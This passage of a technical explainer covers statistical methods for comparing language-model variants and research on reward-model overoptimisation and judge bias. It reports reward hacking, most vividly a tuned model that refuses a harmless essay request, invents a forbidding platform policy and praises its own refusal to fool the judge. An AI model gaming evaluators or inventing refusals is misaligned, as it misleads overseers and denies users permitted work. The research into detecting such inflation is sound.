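|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
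| Koala | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 7B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Dolly v2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| MOSS | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| MPT-7B Instruct | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The models that dropped most, Flan-T5 and StableLM, had respectable win rates but many very low scores. Open Assistant came first under every method. A simpler calculation gave exactly the same order as second-order dominance. It ranked the models by their mean score minus a measure of downside risk, repeated this for several such measures, and merged the rankings. One of the measures is the absolute semideviation, the average amount by which scores fall short of the mean. It is 0.9 for B, which lowers B's result to 0.1, while A's stays at 1.

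A second experiment compared five models on toxicity, using about 20,000 prompts with ten completions each. First- and second-order rankings mostly agreed, and the choice between them mattered less than the text given to the toxicity scorer. On toxic prompts, scoring the prompt and completion together instead of the completion alone moved Llama 2 70B from fourth to first and MPT 30B from first to fourth.

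These models and metrics are old, and none of the scores came from a reward model. The method would need two changes for reward scores. It ranks scores across all prompts together, which doesn't remove prompt offsets, whereas reference quantiles would. Its bootstrap also resamples each model's scores separately, but variants normally answer the same prompts, and Nitsure and colleagues note that their variance formula needs a correction in that case.

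A follow-up, *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024), extends the test to several metrics at once without merging them into one score. This would suit variants scored separately on helpfulness and safety, where the same answer may do well on one and badly on the other.

### When dominance gives no verdict

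A practical objection to dominance is that curves from real models usually cross, so neither model dominates and the test doesn't help an evaluator who has to pick one.

Collecting more data may not be enough to show that one model dominates another. Arnold and colleagues distinguish showing that Y is not dominated by X, which requires only one score at which Y's curve is clearly lower, from showing that Y dominates X, which requires Y's curve to be lower everywhere. The curves of any two models come arbitrarily close together in the extreme tails, where almost no answers lie, so no sample can establish dominance over the whole range of continuous scores. A test can establish it over a range fixed in advance, such as the scores between the 5% and 95% quantiles, if the gap there is large enough.

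The relative test avoids the objection by always producing an order, but that order depends on which other models are compared. Each model's average includes its results against all the others, so adding a thirteenth model could change the order of the first two.

When neither A nor B first-order dominates the other, some people who prefer higher scores should choose A and others B, so no statistic can settle the choice for everyone. The point where the curves cross shows what the choice depends on. For the supervised and reinforcement-tuned models above, it depends on whether anyone will use the top 16% of answers. An evaluator who knows how people will use the model can skip the general test and measure what matters for that use, such as the best-of-4 score or the worst 5% of answers.

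### Quantiles and tail averages

The quantile Q(α) is the score below which a share α of the answers falls. Finance uses the name value at risk for the same idea. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as tail value at risk, averages everything below that point. For scores where higher is better, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ Q(u) du, from 0 to α

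B's 20% quantile is 2, which doesn't reveal its failures. Its worst fifth consists of equal numbers of −8s and 2s, so the 20% CVaR is −3. If the failures scored −80, the quantile would still be 2, but the CVaR would be −39. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer CVaR for this reason. But CVaR depends on the exact values of the lowest scores, where a reward model is least reliable.

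An evaluator also has to decide whether to compute the tail from prompt averages or from individual answers. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms, compares models by the average risk on their worst 5% of prompts. If B fails at random on a tenth of its answers to every prompt, its average score is 1 on every prompt, so the failures show up in a tail of individual answers but not in a tail of prompt averages.

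*Prompt Risk Control* shows how to put a guarantee on such figures. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) use the method to choose between chatbot instructions, but it works equally well for model variants. It scores each candidate's answers on a test set, computes a confidence limit for the entire quantile curve, and uses that to derive a limit on CVaR or any other weighted average of quantiles. It keeps only the candidates whose limit is acceptable. In one example, a company has 25 candidates and wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity score below 0.05. The company then picks the most helpful of the candidates that pass, as measured by average reward. The guarantee requires test prompts drawn independently from the same population as the prompts the model will face in use, though Zollo and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the populations differ.

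Confidence limits on the whole curve F(z) are wide. For n answers and a confidence of 1 − δ, a standard inequality gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), which is 0.061 with 500 answers and 95% confidence. The worst 5% of answers fits inside this margin, so the method has to treat them all as having the worst possible score. For toxicity that score is 1, the top of the scale, but an ordinary reward model has no worst possible score, so the method can't limit how bad those answers might be.

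Chen and colleagues get tighter limits by estimating the error of the tail average directly. Rewritten for rewards, their formula for the standard error is

SE = (1/α) × SD[min(r, Q(α))] / √n

For B's 20% CVaR with 100 independent answers, the formula gives 5 × 3 / 10 = 1.5, compared with 0.3 for the mean. Matching the precision of the mean would take 25 times as many answers. The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, and the proof also assumes that scores have a fixed range. The full method sets limits on human ratings and needs human labels to do so.

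### Distances between distributions

A distance measures how much two distributions differ. Three are common:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves.
- The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest form, is the total area between the curves. It equals the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
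- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two scores are. Its square is the average of k within the first model, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.

With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, as *AgentProv* (2026) explains. The table shows all three statistics for A and B, using the kernel e^(−(a−b)²/2) for MMD.

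| Distance between A and B | Failures score −8 | Failures score −80 |
|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wasserstein | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| MMD squared | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Only the Wasserstein distance depends on how low the failures score. The KS statistic doesn't change because the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions stays the same. The kernel-based statistic doesn't change either, because this kernel gives the same similarity for any two scores more than a few points apart.

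All three give the same result if A and B swap places, so they can't show which model is better. A large distance may mean that training improved the model, damaged it or only changed the spread of its scores. The one-sided KS statistic does indicate direction, because it takes the largest gap in favour of one model. It is 0.9 in B's favour and 0.1 in A's. Both values are positive, so the curves cross.

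Distances suit questions where direction doesn't matter. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses MMD to check whether a company that sells access to a model is serving the one it advertises, and *You've Changed* (2025) applies the KS test to text features to detect a modified model. Evaluators can also use distances to check their own procedure, because two batches of answers from the same variant should differ by no more than chance allows. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind.

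### Pairing and resampling by prompt

Every statistic in this section is an estimate from a limited sample, and the usual formulas for its error assume independent observations. Answers to the same prompt aren't independent. For a difference in means, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a simple remedy. Average each variant's answers to a prompt, take the difference dᵢ between the two averages, and treat each prompt as one observation:

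SE = SD(d) / √M

where M is the number of prompts. Working with differences (pairing) removes whatever the two variants share on a prompt, including its offset. In the example of a model that wins by exactly 1 point on each of a hundred prompts, treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a standard error of about 0.8. The 1-point lead then looks like possible luck. With pairing, every difference is 1 and the standard error is 0.

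In practice, the gains in statistical power are smaller but still large. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on 500 software tasks and couldn't separate them with an unpaired analysis. Pairing the results by task put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

Pooling all the answers as if they were independent makes the standard error too small. If B answers each of 100 prompts four times and always fails on the same ten, pooling its 400 scores gives a standard error of 0.15 for its mean, when the correct figure is 0.3. Prompts can also be related, for example when several ask about the same passage or are translations of one question. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

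There is no convenient formula for the error of a violation ratio or a KS statistic on such data, but a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts handles both:

1. Draw M prompts at random from the original M, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take every answer from every variant, and any reference answers too.
3. Recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat 1,000 times or more, and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

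If the prompts come in related groups, step 1 should draw whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for paired and grouped comparisons.

The bootstrap can't reveal failures that are missing from the sample. If a model fails on 1% of answers but a sample of 100 contains no failures, every resample will also contain none, and the interval for the worst 1% will be far too narrow. Zero failures in 100 independent answers is compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

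### Many tests, and repeated looks

Twelve models make 66 pairs. If the models were all equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about three significant differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 66, or about 0.0008, for each pair. Four variants make only six pairs, but an evaluator who compares them on five statistics runs 30 tests. Choosing one main statistic before looking at the scores keeps the number of main tests at six.

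Adding prompts until a difference becomes significant is also a form of multiple testing. Arnold and colleagues designed a dominance test that allows it. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that X dominates Y. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and picks a score z. On each prompt, the bettor wins if X scores at or below z and Y scores above it, loses in the reverse case, and otherwise gets the stake back. The full test spreads its bets over many values of z. If X dominates Y, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so the evaluator can check after every prompt and reject dominance once the money reaches that amount. The test also allows paired scores, where X and Y answer the same prompts. In a simulation, it needed 117 observations on average to reject a false claim of dominance, slightly fewer than the best conventional test, whose error guarantee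 doesn't hold under repeated checking.

None of these methods accounts for uncertainty about the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied prompted judges and included the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions as sources of error. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. On data from Chatbot Arena, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around the estimate from one judge.

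## When the model was trained against the judge

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring answers more common. Some of those answers score high because they are good, and others because the judge overrates them. Training uses only the score, so it reinforces both kinds. The model therefore gives more overrated answers than it did before training, and scores from the judge used in training overstate how much it improved.

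### Selection on error

Suppose an answer's score equals its true quality plus an error. Across a model's answers to one prompt, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score.

1. The variance of the score is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.414.
2. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The kept answer's average score is therefore 1.766 × 1.414 = 2.50.
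3. Quality and error have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The kept answer's true quality averages 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error.
4. Now let a held-out judge score the same answer. Its errors are as large as the training judge's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them, so its average error on the kept answer is 0.5 × 1.25, or about 0.62. It reports about 1.87.

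Step 3 is a special case of a general rule for bell-shaped quality and error with means of 0:

average quality at score s = s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the held-out judge reports 1.25 × (1 + ρ). At ρ = 0 it is right on average, and at ρ = 1 it repeats the training judge's 2.50. A held-out judge thus helps only as far as its errors are independent of the training judge's. Harder selection raises all three figures in the same proportion:

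| Answers drawn | Training judge | Held-out judge, ρ = 0.5 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 2.49 | 1.66 |

The gap between the two judges' scores underestimates the inflation because it leaves out the errors they share. With 16 answers, the gap is 0.62, half of the true inflation. Averaging a hundred held-out judges doesn't help if each has the same correlation with the training judge, because their average score is still 1.87.

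Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty splits its gains between quality and error in the same way. Ideally, it reweights answers in proportion to e^(score/β), which here equals e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β). This raises average quality and average error by 1/β each. At β = 1, the average score rises by 2 and average quality by 1.

A judge that overrates long answers does so on most prompts, and reinforcement learning against that judge can train the model to write longer answers. A larger test set won't average out the resulting error in the scores.

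### Why base and supervised models escape

Pretraining and ordinary supervised fine-tuning never use the judge's scores, so the judge's errors don't affect the answers of models trained only in these ways. In the example, the starting model averages 0 on true quality and 0 from both judges. Only the tuned model's scores are inflated, and the gap between the two stages is twice as large in the training judge's scores as in true quality.

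The rest of the distribution changes too. The table compares the answer selected from 16 with an ordinary answer from the starting model.

| | By the training judge's scores | By true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the mean | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 94% | 83% |
| Answers below the starting average | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 17 |
| Drop in standard deviation | 46% | 20% |

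An evaluator who saw only the training judge's histogram would conclude that below-average answers had almost disappeared. Some of the shrinkage of the low tail in Meta's Llama 2 plot may be similarly misleading, since the judge that scored the answers had also guided the training.

A model labeled "supervised" can still be influenced by the judge, because developers may use reward scores to select the model or its training data. OpenAI used reward scores to choose both its supervised model and the text it put before GPT-3's prompts. The effect is probably small in such cases, because choosing among a few versions leaves much less room for error than choosing among thousands of answers. It can be larger if the developer filtered the supervised training data with a reward model, as Meta did when it fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 on the highest-scoring answers from earlier versions.

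DPO models fall between models trained against the judge and models trained without it. A reward model trained on the same preference pairs as the DPO model, as Pant's partly was, may have learned the same quirks from the labels.

A base model's score can also be wrong for other reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had language models mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Such an error could favour the earlier stages and offset some of the inflation.

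### Two judges from one dataset

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this inflation in one of the first large RLHF projects, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then tuned language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and scored the results with both. In one set of runs, every language model trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, each trained against a reward model of its own size.

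The two judges agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the training judge gave higher scores than the held-out one. Larger judges were more robust, and models tuned against small judges ended up with low scores from the 52-billion-parameter judge.

This test can't detect errors that both judges learned from their halves of the data. The same pool of crowdworkers supplied both halves, mostly by comparing answers from the same models. The two judges also presumably began from the same pretrained model, which tends to give judges the same blind spots. Bai and colleagues warn that the judges may fail together. Overoptimisation may therefore have begun before 150,000 samples, the point at which it became visible.

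Crowdworkers also compared versions of a later model saved at different points in its training. The researchers converted both the crowdworkers' choices and the reward model's scores into Elo ratings. The reward model predicted a much larger improvement than the crowdworkers' choices supported.

Much of the discrepancy came from the prompts. During training, the model wrote a single reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, while the crowdworkers talked to the competing versions from the first message. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions were much closer to the human ratings. Converting its scores into wins and losses made little further difference, so the problem wasn't just the size of the score gaps.

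An overrated answer could resemble those of an earlier model, which recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The model's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the judge's training data.

The judge's accuracy also fell as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from the earliest models, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from reinforcement-tuned models. Good answers are harder to tell apart, so this doesn't prove exploitation. But it does mean the judge is least reliable when comparing two well-trained variants.

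### A gold judge and two curves

Human ratings are expensive, and tracing a whole curve takes many of them, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, a role called the gold judge. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a supervised 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each smaller judge and tracked the gold score.

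The gold score rose and then fell, while the training judge's score generally kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the training judge and on the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it.

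For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an invented example. The peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 or about 1,400 answers per prompt, and the gain there is 1.25. At d = 5, the chosen answers are no better than random ones. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times further out. (It can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.)

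Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. They then tested it with up to 60,000 answers, and it predicted the result well.

The simple selection model, in which harder selection always raises quality, can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a judge that learned this would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

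Several of their other results bear on comparing variants:

- Larger training judges allowed a higher gold score before the decline. More preference data helped too, but judges of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.
- A starting model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the two judges' scores was almost the same.
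- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Equal KL divergence therefore doesn't mean equal pressure on the judge when the methods differ. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the training judge's score.
- A KL penalty raised the training judge's score at a given divergence but not the gold score. In effect it only stopped training earlier, though this may depend on the training settings.

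The main weakness is that the gold judge is a GPT-3 reward model, like the judges it trained, so any mistakes it shares with them count as quality. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment also leaves out the mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want. The true inflation could be larger than the curves show.

The problem persists without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The win rates followed the same curve as in reinforcement learning, including the decline. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

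### How much preference data protects

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model of selection much like the example above. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain in quality is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

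where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once the data term is the smaller one, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling, and a score that climbs past the ceiling is inflated.

The data term grows very slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

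To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and training judges from the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each training judge. This peak rose almost exactly in line with the square root of ln M, though for the smallest judge a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. The pattern also held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. They selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model, so the formula still needs to be tested under real reinforcement learning.

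### Reasoning judges and a misleading benchmark score

Gao and colleagues expected their curves to break down once models could actively manipulate a judge, which they thought the models of 2022 couldn't do. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) reported something close to this. The gold judge was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which graded answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its grades. Some of these judges graded immediately, while others learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned in writing first.

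Liu and colleagues then tuned three small chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. They tested the models on 1,000 new prompts during training. Nearly all of them eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 with their training judge.

When the training judge didn't reason, the gold judge's score eventually fell. A larger training judge only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed fast. The table includes two further versions of the experiment. Agreement is 100 for perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 for chance.

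| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rises |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's example | 85.1 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's example | 86.0 | Falls |

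A judge's agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted how well it would work in training. The two 4-billion-parameter judges were less than a point apart in agreement, yet one failed and the other did not. The judge with the highest agreement in the table was one of those that failed.

The gold scores rose as the model learned to trick the gold judge. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The tuned Llama model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned this exact request. The gold judge treated the policy as real and gave the answer a 9. Liu and colleagues read over 100 of the model's answers and found the same strategy throughout. The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against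 such tricks, and adding more rules didn't help.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, all leading models in 2025. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

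A second Llama model, tuned against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers included made-up requirements that they met but the opponent's answers might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as part of the user's request.

These scores don't reflect real quality. A model that refuses to write a harmless essay isn't one of the best creative writers of its year, even if two judges score the refusal highly. The tuned Qwen models didn't reach the same benchmark scores, so the result isn't inevitable. But an evaluator who relied on scores alone would have had no warning, because the training judge, a much larger gold judge and a public benchmark with a third judge all gave high scores. The evaluator could have found the problem by reading ten answers.

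The selection model suggests why the gold judge failed as a check. The successful training judges had learned from its grades and reasoning, so they probably inherited its weaknesses, and a model that exploited those weaknesses was also exploiting the gold judge. GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the experiment can't show whether a judge from another company would also have overrated the model.

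### Do errors carry over to unrelated judges?

Other recent experiments suggest that tricks learned against one judge often work on others, to varying degrees. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested whether tricks that worked on judges from one family would also work on Llama-3.2-3B, a judge from another. Tricks found against the two larger judges partly transferred, scoring 0.07 to 0.36 on the paper's measure of transfer. Those found against the smallest judge mostly failed, scoring 0.05 and −0.18. This may be because stronger judges share more of their faults with other judges than weak ones do.

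The same paper describes a 2026 experiment by Zhou on school mathematics, where a program can check the answers. As Qwen3 models were trained on a judge's verdicts, the judge accepted more and more of their solutions, but their accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families accepted the wrong solutions too, so in a case like this, a held-out judge would have shown an improvement even though accuracy had not risen.

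A judge built in a different way isn't necessarily independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares prompted language models with specialised decision models, including one called Jev. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and a decision model from a second company showed a similar overlap. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard, but the data can't separate them.

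*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) advises against using the names of models or their makers to infer that judges are independent. The relevant correlation is between the judges' errors on answers the optimised model can give. Two judges might make unrelated mistakes on ordinary text and still both accept an answer that includes an invented policy.

### The same rubric in training and testing

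Many developers now train with rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain or avoid and give each item a weight. A prompted judge checks the items, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies. Scores can be inflated if the judge misapplies the rubric or if the rubric leaves out something important. Replacing the judge can fix only the misapplication.

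Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers identified the rubric items that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

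| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited items that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. This is consistent with results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the model tuned with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model tuned with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

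The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit to answers that met only part of a requirement, implied a point without stating it, or mentioned the right topic but not the specific claim. A strong judge may therefore share many of a weak judge's errors, as the results on transfer also suggest.

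In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The gold score declined on new prompts with different rubrics. On a difficult part of HealthBench, it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then slipped, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On a science benchmark, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

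Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. This is a good reason to score several checkpoints from a training run, not just the last. But a gold judge whose errors change as the model changes could still give misleading scores, as Liu and colleagues' judge did.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's items at each training step, so that no item is a constant target. In the science runs, this reduced the fall from about 21 points to between 16 and 18. It hardly changed the peak, which suggests the method slows overoptimisation without teaching the model much more.

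The problem of an incomplete rubric showed up when Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model tuned with the strong judge to the model it had started from, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the tuned model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The judges and models were the same in both tests, so the rubric accounts for the reversal.

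When the panel rated answers without the rubric, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The rubrics encouraged this, since about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include and under 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults. The tuned model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

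A shared rubric works like a shared error in the selection model. Three judges from three companies can all apply it correctly and still give the same inflated result. The ratings without a rubric are also limited, because the researchers compared the panel with human experts only on individual rubric items, not on overall preferences, and trained each version only once.

Another warning sign needs no outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the tuned model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's requirements. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising until training ended. The method also relies on the rubric, so it can't reveal what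 the rubric omits.

Gains from rubric training sometimes persist under another judge. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports training runs with three judges: a 32-billion-parameter model, a 235-billion-parameter model and a leading commercial model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, gave the three tuned models similar ratings, all well above the supervised model's. Errors peculiar to one training judge are unlikely to explain gains that appeared with all three, but errors shared by all four judges could.

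## When the judge and the model share a pretrained model

A judge may be biased towards a model even if the judge wasn't used to train it. If a chat model and a judge are both built on Llama, for example, what Llama learned in pretraining can shape both the chat model's answers and the judge's scores for them.

### What preference training leaves in place

A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal state at the end of the answer:

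r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

The state h comes from the copied language model, and the weights w are the new last layer. Preference training adjusts both, but only as much as needed to fit the training pairs. Suppose no pair compares an answer that stresses independence with an equally good one that stresses friendship. Training is then unlikely to change the gap between their scores much, and the gap depends mostly on how the copied network already represents the two ideas. Two judges built from different pretrained models can therefore fit the same pairs equally well and still disagree about other answers. Preference sets are also much smaller than pretraining data, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs compared with trillions of tokens.

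Strengths and weaknesses also carry over from the starting model to the judge. Malik and colleagues trained judges from several starting models on the same preference data. The judge built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, scored 71.6 on the mathematics questions of RewardBench 2, compared with 69.9 for a judge built on a Llama model ten times its size. Judges built on the DPO version of Tülu 3 scored lower on safety than judges built on the supervised version (86.0 against 89.8), and the DPO version is itself weaker on safety than the supervised version.

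Many leading judges are built from the same family of pretrained models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found that at least half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, were built from Llama 3 models in December 2024. But when they trained judges from 40 different chat models, the best one in each size class beat the Llama-based judge's accuracy by 3% to 14%. An evaluator who picked three judges from the top of that leaderboard would probably have picked some built from closely related models.

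### Freedom and love

One-word answers are convenient for exposing inherited tendencies, because a reward model can score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 study that did this for the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two judges on the same preference data, but the one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one based on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

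The 2026 study tested ten leading judges, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary for every version would have taken too much computation, so the main analysis used words from dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One dictionary separates words about agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "skills"), from words about communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends").

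Llama-based judges ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based judges did, and Gemma-based judges ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the judges were responding to what the words meant as answers, not just favoring certain words regardless of the question. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, usually called a medium effect.

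However, even the Llama-based judges had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based judges averaged 5 and 0. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. Llama-based judges ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based judges ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, but only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

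Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the language models on which the reward models were built. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers. Llama ranked agency nouns higher, while Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions. The split therefore existed before either model was trained on preference data.

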